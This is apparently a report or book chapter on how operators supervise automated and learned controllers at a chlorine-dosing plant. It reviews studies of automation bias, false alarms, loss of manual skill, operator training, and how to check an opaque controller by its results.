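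### Alarms that nobody believes

People also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that is right. Researchers call this disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) identifies false alarms as a frequent cause. False alarms are hard to avoid because real faults are rare. Suppose a program at the chlorine plant tests for a fault every ten minutes, or about 1,000 times a week, and one of those tests coincides with a real fault. The program detects 99 percent of real faults and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the tests it runs when nothing is wrong.

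real alarms per week: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1

false alarms per week: 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20

Only one alarm in 21 is real, even though the program's stated accuracy sounds high. An operator who ignores every alarm is right 95 percent of the time but misses a real fault every week.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also delays or misses some real ones. Another solution is to sound the alarm only when two sensors agree. If their false alarms are independent, both sensors will give one at the same time about 0.4 times a week, and seven in ten alarms will be real. The share of real problems detected falls from 99 to 98 percent. But the false alarms may not be independent, because air bubbles in a shared pipe could set off both sensors at once.

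A study of airline operations, *Pre-arrival OCC decision support for aircraft turnaround coordination*, recommends setting alert thresholds according to how many alerts one operator can handle in a shift. That is sensible for advice about late aircraft, but at a waterworks it could hide dangerous faults. The plant might need more operators or an automatic response instead.

People can also come to distrust a system after a few memorable errors. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen a program make mistakes avoided it even though it performed better than they did. Stress can have a similar effect. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this and relied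 on their own mistaken judgement.

Operators in the same control room can rely on automation both too much and too little. An operator who has learned to dismiss alarms may still take the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong.

### How professionals respond to wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments on AI advice come from medicine, where researchers can find many professionals and cases with known answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

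*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reported a less favourable result for pathologists, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 estimates with advice, they moved to the AI's side of a medically important threshold 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Time pressure made the errors from these wrong changes larger, but not more frequent.

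The pathologists' 38 harmful changes amount to about 7 percent of their 560 estimates, but most of these cases may have given them no opportunity to make this mistake, which requires the expert to be right at first and the AI to be wrong. In the dermatology experiment, 48 of 736 decisions met this condition, and the physicians abandoned their correct answer in 17 of them. That is 2 percent of all decisions, but 35 percent of the cases in which the physician was the only safeguard. A plant that reports its operators' performance should likewise calculate the error rate from only the cases in which the system was wrong and the operator was right at first.

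One of several standards for excessive reliance, listed in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), compares how often people accept wrong advice when they would have been right alone with how often they accept correct advice when they would have been wrong. The dermatology figures are 35 and 64 percent, so by this standard the physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent and did not rely on the system too much. For a storm barrier or a chlorine plant, losing a third of the correct judgements could still be unacceptable.

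Experience can reduce automation bias, but not reliably. In a 2023 experiment that *Augmentation or erosion* reviews, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80 to 20 percent, and that of very experienced readers from 82 to 46 percent. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, a higher error rate than a hospital would probably accept. In aviation, by contrast, an earlier study by Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found experienced pilots more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

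Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time and the public 23 percent, and only the cadets responded clearly to whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. Skill at the task could also explain it, because people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, which is close to chance.

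### Explanations, confidence and deciding first

If people accept wrong advice because they can't see what it is based on, an explanation should help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients. One group worked alone. The others saw a language model's output, which was either a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

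The group that saw the model's step-by-step reasoning did best, 12.2 percentage points above the group without help. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4 percent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with a bare diagnosis. These figures give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Some of the benefit probably came from better advice, since the model was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave a single answer.

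Radiologists who saw the ranked list adopted a wrong first choice in 80 percent of cases when the explanation was also wrong. Doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses, so the list may have looked as though that work was already done. A control room screen that ranks five responses to a falling chlorine level could mislead operators in the same way.

Evidence that seems to support an answer can also mislead. The physicians in the dermatology experiment judged whether the AI's sources supported its answer. When the AI was right, they adopted its answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34 percent if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 92 percent of the time if they saw no support for the AI's answer, but only 35 percent if they did. The last two figures are based on 25 and 23 decisions. Chanda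 and colleagues also did not assign the support at random, so physicians already inclined to believe the AI may have been more likely to see support in its sources.

Explanations seem to help when checking them is easier than solving the problem from scratch, a condition that *Trusting the Tool* takes from earlier research. An operator can check "Dose raised because cloudiness went from 3 to 9 units" against a separate cloudiness meter, but has no such easy check for "Dose raised because conditions resemble earlier storms". In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), professional controllers watched AI agents direct simulated traffic on a display that marked which aircraft each agent considered relevant. They saw that one agent was taking into account the risk of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although the difference in speed was only 12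 knots, "which is basically nothing". The display let them compare the agent's reasoning with something they already knew how to judge. The sessions did not measure whether the controllers would have caught a dangerous error.

Showing the AI's confidence is a simpler measure. In the experiment in *Engaging with AI* (2025), seeing confidence levels led people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Visual explanations helped only slightly, and people who had to answer reflective questions still tended to follow wrong advice. But confidence levels are useful only if they are accurate, and a learned controller may show 95 percent confidence in a wrong decision when conditions are unlike its training data.

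Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* and *Trusting the Tool* both cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance, probably because it makes people look at the case for themselves. However, the dermatologists and the pathologists all answered first and still gave up correct answers. The order may also matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

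Choosing a dose before seeing the program's recommendation also takes time, so a plant could not require it for every dose. It could hide the recommendation for one decision in 20 until the operator has entered a dose. That would keep operators in practice, and engineers could investigate differences between the two doses. Telling people about the problem has a narrower effect. Skitka found in a later experiment that training people about both types of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

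### From students to control rooms

None of the trials of AI advice described here involved people who run a power grid or a waterworks. Researchers who want large samples often have to use students, because licensed operators are few and busy. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes how the US nuclear regulator turned to college students for this reason. The regulator then repeated part of the work with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator, which is a good way to test how far the student results apply.

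Two of the regulator's later simulator experiments suggest that the level of automation affects people less predictably than designers might hope. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared automation that waits for the operator's consent with automation that acts unless the operator objects. The second kind sped up some responses, but it didn't consistently reduce workload and sometimes increased it. Participants trusted both kinds about equally. Their existing trust in automation predicted how they used it, so two operators on the same shift may check the same controller quite differently.

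The effect Skitka found probably occurs in control rooms too, since professionals make the same errors, as the radiologists did. In an older flight simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 75 percent of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist told them to, compared with 25 percent with a traditional checklist. The size of the effect in a control room is much harder to predict, because some differences from the laboratory would make it larger and others would make it smaller.

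Operators have more at stake than students, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* warns that people may agree with an AI more readily when mistakes have no consequences. Operators also know their task, and *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own work than when online workers did unfamiliar ones. Operators learn where their tools fail, too. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes British air traffic controllers who work safely with imperfect tools because they know, from experience and from colleagues, when not to rely on them.

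On the other hand, the students in Skitka's experiment faced an event about every 40 seconds and an error by the aid every five or six minutes. An operator may go months without seeing the controller make a serious mistake, and so has far longer to come to expect that it will be right. Operators also need time to learn a tool's weak points, and retraining a learned controller can make that knowledge out of date overnight.

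A plant therefore can't use Skitka's miss rate, or the dermatologists', as an estimate for its own staff. When it tests them with planted faults in a simulator, it should mix in correct outputs that look unusual, because otherwise an operator who rejects every recommendation would get a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) requires any test of how people use AI to measure both how often they catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

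## Loss of awareness and manual skill

Even an operator who distrusts a controller, checks it often and notices that it has failed may be unable to take over. The operator may lack situation awareness, which is knowledge of the system's current state, what that state means and what will happen next, or may have lost the skill to run the process by hand. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. After a period of only monitoring, people are worse at detecting failures and at controlling the process themselves.

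Operators lose awareness and manual skill at different speeds. An operator can lose track of a plant's state during one quiet shift and catch up in half an hour, if there is time. Manual skill fades over months or years, and nobody can relearn it during an emergency.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued in five pages that automating a plant can make its operators' work harder. The argument runs roughly as follows:

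1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. Operators keep the rest, which mostly means watching the automation and taking over in abnormal conditions.
2. To take over, an operator needs manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of its state.
3. People acquire and keep all three by running the process.
4. Once the automation runs the process, operators get little of that practice.
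5. They have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when control is hardest.
6. Automation therefore demands more of operators in an emergency and prepares them less well for it.

Most of the argument depends on the third step. Experienced operators adjust a process smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Suppose a storm has lowered the reading at the chlorine plant to 0.6, and a new dose again takes 30 minutes to show at the sensor. An operator who doses by hand every day raises the dose by 0.4 and waits. An operator who last did so two years ago raises it by 0.4, sees no change after 10 minutes, and raises it by another 0.4, then does the same at 20 minutes. The level eventually climbs to 1.8. The operator now has to work out whether the pump is faulty or the dose was wrong, and Bainbridge expected this confusion in anyone out of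 practice.

Knowledge of the process fades too, much as people forget a school subject after the exam. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, because people remember such knowledge by using it and seeing whether it works. Operators also need time to build a picture of the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic controller at a minute's notice has to make decisions without that picture.

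Good automation can also hide the early signs of trouble. Suppose the chlorine solution in the tank is slowly losing strength. The controller compensates by running the pump faster, going from 40 percent of its capacity to 95, and the outlet reading stays at 1.0. When the pump reaches 100 percent, the chlorine level at the outlet starts to fall, which surprises an operator who has watched only that reading. Bainbridge recommended that the automation report unusual changes in what it controls, which here is the pump speed.

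Asking operators to watch more closely is unlikely to work. According to the research Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Alarms therefore have to monitor for abnormal conditions, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Keeping a log does not guarantee attention either, since people can copy down a number without taking it in.

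The argument does not apply to every plant. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the automation can do it, so nobody has to take over. For failures that are over within seconds, Bainbridge's advice was to install a reliable automatic response or, if that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, not to build the plant. The problem is greatest where a process has to keep running and leaves people minutes or hours to act, as a water supply often does.

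The effect may also take decades to appear. In 1983, many operators of automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that the plants were relying on skills that later generations would not have. A plant could therefore seem safe after it was automated, then become less safe as its older staff retired.

### The simulated spacecraft cabin

Psychologists have tested parts of this argument with a computer simulation of the air supply in a spacecraft cabin. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits while the participant supervises. Occasionally something breaks, such as a valve that leaks or a sensor that gives false readings, and an alarm comes on. The participant has to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair takes. Participants also have side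 tasks, such as writing down the carbon dioxide level every minute.

Real spacecraft have had less automation than this research might suggest. Jones (2019) recounts in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* that NASA wanted a single supervisory system for the space station's life support, found it infeasible in the early 1990s, and later concentrated on making the separate parts more reliable. But the simulated task still shares the relevant features of control room work, which are long automatic operation, occasional faults and a period of manual control.

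*Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three aids. The simplest was a computerised guide to finding faults. The second diagnosed the fault and recommended a remedy, and the third also carried out the remedy unless the participant stopped it. In 10 percent of the trials the aid failed completely and people had to manage alone. They then took longer to identify faults, as expected, but the delay was worse with the second aid than with the third, even though the third automated more. Records of which readings people looked at suggested that those with the third aid, who did not have to carry out repairs, had used the time to study the faults.

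This result suggests that more automation does not always reduce awareness. However, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) caution in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that the third aid always waited for a fixed time before acting, so people gained nothing by agreeing quickly and could use the time to look at the readings. The wait may have helped more than the automation did. If so, a control room could try a short compulsory delay before the "accept" button works, wherever the process allows it.

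Manzey and colleagues ran a similar experiment without the fixed delay. They trained 56 engineering students for a day and divided them into four groups of 14, one of which never had an aid. The next day, everyone worked through five blocks of 40 minutes. All groups worked manually in the first and last blocks, and the aids were available in the three between. The aids' diagnoses were all correct except one at the end of the fourth block.

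| What the aid did | Average time to order the right repair | Time with oxygen out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Manual control in the last block, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 | Better |
| Also listed the necessary actions | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 | Better |
| Also carried them out once the student agreed | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 | Slightly worse |

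While the aids worked, the students got the best results with the one that did the most. When they had to manage alone again, those who had carried out the repairs themselves kept the oxygen within limits better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had made the repairs did not improve. All three groups could still diagnose faults, probably because they had stayed in practice by checking the aid's diagnoses.

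The experiment therefore supports a narrow version of Bainbridge's third step, that people get better at the tasks they do themselves but not at those the machine does for them. It is weaker evidence that people lose a skill they have already mastered, because the students had learned the task only the day before and were still improving. Manzey and colleagues call the effect on manual control weak, and suggest that it may be larger over years than in a few hours in a laboratory.

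Leaving the repairs to the students did not stop some of them from following the aid's wrong diagnosis. Between 5 and 7 students in each group with an aid followed it, while one of the 14 students without an aid misjudged the same fault. These errors were mostly due to automation bias and had little to do with lost skill.

### After a night without sleep

The same three researchers repeated the experiment with 32 students, who each took part twice, once during the day and once from four to eight in the morning after more than 20 hours awake. Half the students had the aid that only diagnosed faults, and the other half had the one that also carried out repairs. The researchers thought tired people might rely on the aid to save effort.

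The students instead checked diagnoses more thoroughly at night. They looked at 97 percent of the readings needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent during the day, and took about three seconds longer. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, 7 of the 16 students working during the day followed it, compared with 1 of the 16 working at night. The students may have been trying to make up for their tiredness, or keeping busy to stay awake.

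With this extra care, the students rated the work as more effortful and reacted more slowly in a side task. When the aid was taken away, those who had relied on it for repairs had more trouble with manual control at night than during the day, while those with the simpler aid did not. This difference was statistically borderline, but it would matter in a control room if tired operators can spot an automated controller's mistakes quite well but have trouble taking over from it, as the result suggests they may.

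The comparison of 7 with 1 is based on only a few students, who knew that researchers were testing them after a sleepless night. An operator working a fifth night shift in a row, with no fault since the first, has less reason to make a special effort. The result does show that checking can hold up when other abilities do not, but it doesn't justify long shifts.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

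A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, including the ones with the cabin, to test whether people cope worse with a failure when automation has been doing more of the work. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. An aid counted as more automated if it took over more stages of the task, or more of the work within a stage. For each measure, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if results always rise with the degree of automation, −1 if they always fall and 0 if there is no relation.

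| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. It seemed strongest in the six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses or carries out actions. In these experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. These results suggest that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

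The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both were cabin experiments with engineering students, the one with 56 participants and the one with the sleepless night. Excluding them shrinks the average for manual performance from −0.34 to about −0.17, based on the remaining seven experiments. The method also records whether a difference was statistically significant but not how large it was, so when an experiment compares two aids, any significant difference gives +1 or −1. The sleep-loss experiment therefore counts as −1, although its students struggled mainly at night.

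### Professional crews

The strongest opposition to the lumberjack effect comes from Jamieson and Skraaning, two researchers who work with nuclear plant simulators. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. One of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

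*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) summarises four older simulator studies. In one, from 2009, automation took a nuclear plant from a cold start to half power while operators supported it when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators seemed to have lost track of what the plant was doing, had experts examine 17 likely cases, and concluded that the expected losses of awareness had not occurred. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how people handled failures, but the participants worked alone and most were engineers, not licensed operators.

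The most direct test used licensed crews in a full-scale simulator and varied how much a computer automated their operating procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with failures.

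Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the meta-analysis, raise several objections in their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the simulator study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close while the computerised procedures kept working, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives bad advice. An aid that still works may well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

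They also question how the study measured awareness, because operators reported which plant readings were important at a given moment, not what those readings were. An operator at the chlorine plant can know that the outlet valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study also did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it might have missed a real difference in handling failures. The crews' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did fit the lumberjack effect, as Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 summary also shows.

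These are good reasons not to treat the simulator study as a refutation, but the meta-analysis is still limited because most of its participants were students. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real control rooms.

The two sets of results could both be right. Students who lose their aid after two hours have only a day's training to rely on, while licensed operators have years of practice and colleagues in the same room. Much the same would follow from Bainbridge's warning about plants that depend on older skills. Crews who learned to run a plant before its procedures were automated should do well when something breaks, but their success is little evidence of how crews who have only known the automated version would do. The US nuclear regulator's research in *Novices as models of expert operators* supports using students to study workload, but that doesn't settle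 whether they can be used to study lost skill.

A better test would use professional crews, some trained before the automation arrived and some after, and would make the automation itself fail. It would record what the crews knew about the plant just before the failure and how well they ran it by hand afterwards. Until someone runs such a test, plant managers have more reason to worry about their newest operators than about their most experienced ones. They also have more reason to worry about a controller failure than about a valve failure.

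### Keeping some of the work

The cabin experiments give the best evidence for leaving some tasks to operators. Students who carried out repairs themselves were later better at manual control. Similarly, in an older planning experiment by Endsley and Kiris, which Manzey and colleagues describe, people took longer to make decisions after their expert system was removed. The slowdown was greatest for those whose system had needed only their consent.

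However, leaving work with the operator has drawbacks in everyday operation. In the cabin, oxygen was out of range for 35 to 40 seconds longer when students made the repairs. Bainbridge also cites an experiment in which a computer aid made results worse because the operator still made every decision and also had to check the computer. Leaving work with the operator makes most sense for tasks that the operator will have to do when the automation fails, and where a slower response does little harm in the meantime.

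A plant can also keep the automation but switch it off regularly so that operators stay in practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Suppose the learned controller at the chlorine plant saves €200 a day in chemicals over manual dosing. If each of three shifts doses by hand for an hour, the plant gives up an eighth of that saving, or €25 a day. The operating limits can stay on during the exercise so that a dosing mistake does not affect the town's water.

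This remedy follows directly from the finding that people improve at what they do, though no experiment described here tested it on working operators. However, a careful supervisor will schedule the manual hour for calm weather, so operators will get little practice with storms. Some automation also works too fast for people to do the same work manually.

### Practising failures

Operators can use simulators to practise handling difficult conditions. According to Bainbridge, how realistic the simulator must be depends on the skill being taught. A very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, such as the 30-minute delay at the chlorine plant, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a faithful copy of the controls. Training for faults that develop over time requires a simulator whose readings change, because a still picture of the control panel can't show a trend.

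No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems, and thought it ironic to drill operators in following instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves. The nuclear industry has gone furthest with simulators. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US regulator required simulator courses that covered abnormal and emergency scenarios.

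Training should include failures of the automation as well as of the plant. Manzey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 88 students and the most automated cabin aid. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong, the next 5 or 20 were right, and the one after that was wrong again. Of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail, 2 (4.5 percent) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 (20 percent) of the 44 who had not.

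The students' trust in the aid recovered slowly after the early failure, but they kept checking it, looking at 97 percent of the necessary readings compared with 92 percent in the other group. All 88 students had been warned that the aid could fail, so letting people see a failure seems to be more effective than only telling them it can happen. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 11 errors in total. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, whereas a control room would need the effect to last for months.

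Failures staged to keep operators alert should take place in a simulator. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a working system if it were made to fail more often for this purpose.

### Showing operators what the automation is doing

If people lose track of a plant because they can't see what the automation is doing, displaying its actions should help. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped when the automation controlled individual components, but not when it took over whole procedures. They advise caution in extending the idea to automation that works more like an agent.

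Operators may find an automated procedure harder to follow than an automated valve controller. One line on a screen can describe what a valve controller is doing, while a procedure has many steps, and following them all on a display is nearly as much work as carrying them out. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that a display that makes everything obvious may help operators react quickly but leave them knowing less about the process in the long run, because people remember information better if they have had to think about it.

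### Training grid operators in 2026

Current training for grid operators covers awareness more directly than manual skill. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes courses in a simulated control room at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where operators can earn credit towards their professional certification. In earlier sessions with four utilities, the trainer interrupted the simulation from time to time to ask what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. These questions match the three parts of situation awareness.

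The trainers found that awareness alone did not capture how operators think, because they moved quickly from describing the grid to planning what to do about it. A newer 12-hour course therefore teaches critical thinking. Operators practise assessing a situation, drawing conclusions and choosing a course of action, with simulator exercises along the way. One exercise records which screens an operator opens after a generator fails, and compares them with an ideal sequence in two ways:

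content accuracy = steps in both sequences ÷ (steps in both + extra steps + missing steps)

order accuracy = longest run of shared steps in the right order ÷ number of shared steps

The steps in such a run need not be next to each other. Suppose the ideal sequence is alarms, generation, voltage and power flow, and an operator opens alarms, voltage, generation and the weather forecast. Three screens match, one is extra and one is missing, so content accuracy is 3 ÷ 5, or 60 percent. The longest run in the right order contains two of the three shared screens, so order accuracy is 67 percent. The scores would reveal an operator who never looks at power flow, but they would also penalise one who opens the weather forecast for a good reason. Bainbridge wanted training to encourage that sort of improvisation.

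The laboratory has also designed AI training for operators without a technical background. In one example, operators study cases that a particular tool classified correctly and incorrectly, and learn to recognise where it tends to go wrong. This is milder than what the students in the cabin experienced, since the operators don't have to catch a mistake while busy with something else.

Fallon's plan compares operators' performance at the start of the course with their performance in a final case study. That can show whether they have learned something, but not how long they will retain it. A utility could find out by repeating the exercise after six months with the forecasting and advisory tools switched off, and use the results to decide how often its operators need to practise.

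## Supervising a controller that operators cannot explain

Training and simulator practice can restore an operator's own skills. They help less when the operator knows the plant well but still can't explain why the controller changed the dose. What helps then depends on whether anyone could explain the change.

### Who could explain it?

Suppose the dose at a chlorine plant drops by a third every Sunday at 2 a.m., and the operator on duty does not know why.

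The reason for a rule may have been forgotten. In 2011 an engineer wrote a rule to lower the dose at weekends, when a paper mill upstream discharged nothing and the river was cleaner. The engineer has retired and the mill has closed, so the rule now lowers the dose for no reason. Anyone who opens the program can find the rule in an afternoon and delete it. To avoid outdated rules, the plant can give every rule a written purpose, an owner and a review date, and teach the rules to new operators.

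At another plant, only the vendor can explain the controller, which came inside a dosing unit and runs a program that is a trade secret. The vendor's engineers could say at once that the unit runs at a reduced rate while it cleans its own sensor. Training the operator wouldn't help, because the plant doesn't have this information. The remedy is a contract that requires the vendor to provide it. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and advises plants to demand details of the AI features, a list of the software components and the location of the computers that run the models. It also wants vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. For the night shift, the contract would need to include a telephone number that somebody answers. A small town may have too little buying power to get such terms. It might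 then do better with a simpler controller, and CISA advises owners to check whether established technology meets their needs before they buy AI.

At a plant with a learned controller, there may be nobody who can explain why the controller acts as it does. The vendor's engineers can print every weight in the network and still not know why, for example, it behaves differently on Sunday nights. Better records or a better contract can't supply an explanation that nobody has. The plant has to either limit what the controller can do and test how it behaves, or give the learned part less to do. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) proposes giving it less to do in chemical plants. Experts design the sequence of steps and the ordinary controllers that carry them out, and a trained network only adjusts the numbers in them, within a range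 that experts have certified. Operators still can't explain why the network sets a particular number, but they can read what the plant will do next.

Research may eventually make learned controllers easier to explain. *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes a claim that AI systems are easier to interpret than feared, which drew wide attention in late 2026. Operators would still need explanations they can check in the control room, since in the trial with radiologists, step-by-step reasoning did not make them any less likely to follow wrong advice.

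Many learned controllers come from a vendor, so operators often can't explain them both because the model is opaque and because the vendor hasn't told them how it was trained. The vendor can't explain each dose, but it can say which sensors the controller uses, which years of data it learned from and what the training rewarded. The model's opacity is not a good reason to withhold these details. The plant needs to know, for example, if the training data included no floods.

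### Surprising moves, right and wrong

One might argue that an operator who can't predict a controller can't recognise its errors. People usually notice a fault because a machine does something they didn't expect. If they have no firm expectation, nothing stands out, and they can only accept or distrust everything the controller does.

At 03:00 on Tuesday, the learned controller at a chlorine plant cuts the dose from 1.6 to 1.1 milligrams per litre, although the outlet reading is steady at 1.0. The formula it replaced would have left the dose unchanged. The cut is correct because a reservoir upstream has released clean water, which uses up less chlorine, and the meter at the river intake shows cloudiness falling from 6 units to 1. At 03:00 on Thursday the controller makes the same cut, but this time the river hasn't changed and the cloudiness meter is broken. Half an hour later the outlet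 reading falls to 0.5.

At 03:00 the screen looks the same on both nights and the operator is surprised both times, so the operator can't use surprise to tell the good dose from the bad one. If the controller sets 100 surprising doses a year and 90 are right, an operator who accepts them all lets ten wrong doses through, and one who rejects them all blocks 90 right ones.

This supports the argument, but on Thursday the operator lacks knowledge of the river. A two-minute test with a hand-held cloudiness meter would read 1 on Tuesday and 6 on Thursday, and the operator could act on those readings without knowing how the controller works. If the test confirmed 85 of the 90 right moves and only 2 of the 10 wrong ones, the operator would block eight wrong moves and five right ones a year.

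An operator who can predict a controller may still miss its errors. The formula with K in it is fully predictable, yet it overdoses when slime coats the outlet sensor. An operator who compares the pump only with the formula will see that the two match and miss the overdose.

Predictability does save time. An operator who knows the dose should be 1.6 can react to a dose of 1.1 at 03:00, while one who has to wait for the outlet reading loses 30 minutes. On the hot day described earlier, when the margin was minus 20 minutes, that delay would determine whether weak water reached the town. The argument for predictability is therefore strongest when operators must catch an error before its effects show and no independent test is quick enough.

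### Checking results instead of reasons

For slower problems, operators can supervise a controller they cannot explain by checking its results. Few operators could derive the chemistry that makes particles clump together in a treatment tank, but all of them can measure whether the water comes out clear. In the same way, they can judge a learned controller by whether the chlorine level stays near 1.0 and inside fixed limits. This works well when results appear quickly, when the plant gets thousands of them across all conditions, and when the instruments are accurate, but any of these requirements can go unmet.

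A year of ten-minute readings gives more than 52,000 results, nearly all from ordinary weather. If the river has two severe storms a year, five years give only ten results for storms. Even if the controller handled all ten correctly, that record would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a controller that fails in one severe storm out of four. An operator who trusts the controller in a storm because of the 52,000 results is relying on evidence mostly from ordinary weather.

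A controller could cause slow damage while keeping the chlorine reading at the outlet at exactly 1.0. It might speed the pump up and slow it down 500 times a day, wearing the pump out in two years instead of ten. When the river is full of organic matter, it might add far more chlorine, which forms more of the harmful by-products. Only maintenance records or a laboratory test, perhaps four times a year, would reveal the problem. Engineers can train a controller to reduce such damage, but only the kinds they have thought of. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for wear in power stations that store energy by pumping water uphill.

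**Faulty sensors.** An outlet sensor stuck at 1.0 would make the controller's record look excellent. The plant can add a second sensor, and it can also check some instruments with simple physics. If meters show 400 cubic metres of water an hour flowing into a tank and 350 flowing out, the tank should gain 50 cubic metres an hour. If the level meter shows no change, either one of the three instruments is wrong or the tank is leaking.

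*BALLAST* (2026), a design for protecting industrial control systems from hackers, includes this kind of check. It compares sensor readings with a simulation of the plant and tests both against conservation of mass. One rule raises an alarm when the readings and simulation agree but violate conservation of mass, which could happen if an attacker had corrupted both. Another raises it when they suddenly diverge but the mass balance still holds. These rules cover more cases than comparing sensors with the simulation alone, but a mass balance of the water does not show how much chlorine it contains.

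### Bringing a learned controller into service

Engineers can catch some of what outcome checks miss, both before and after they hand over control. Suppose engineers at the chlorine plant want to replace its formula with the learned controller from those two nights.

The plant sets independent limits first, so that they don't depend on how well the later tests go. Training can teach the controller to respect the limits by deducting points whenever the chlorine level leaves the permitted range. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling systems, notes that such penalties give no hard guarantee at every decision. The program learns to avoid violations in the situations it has practised, but it may still cause one in a new situation.

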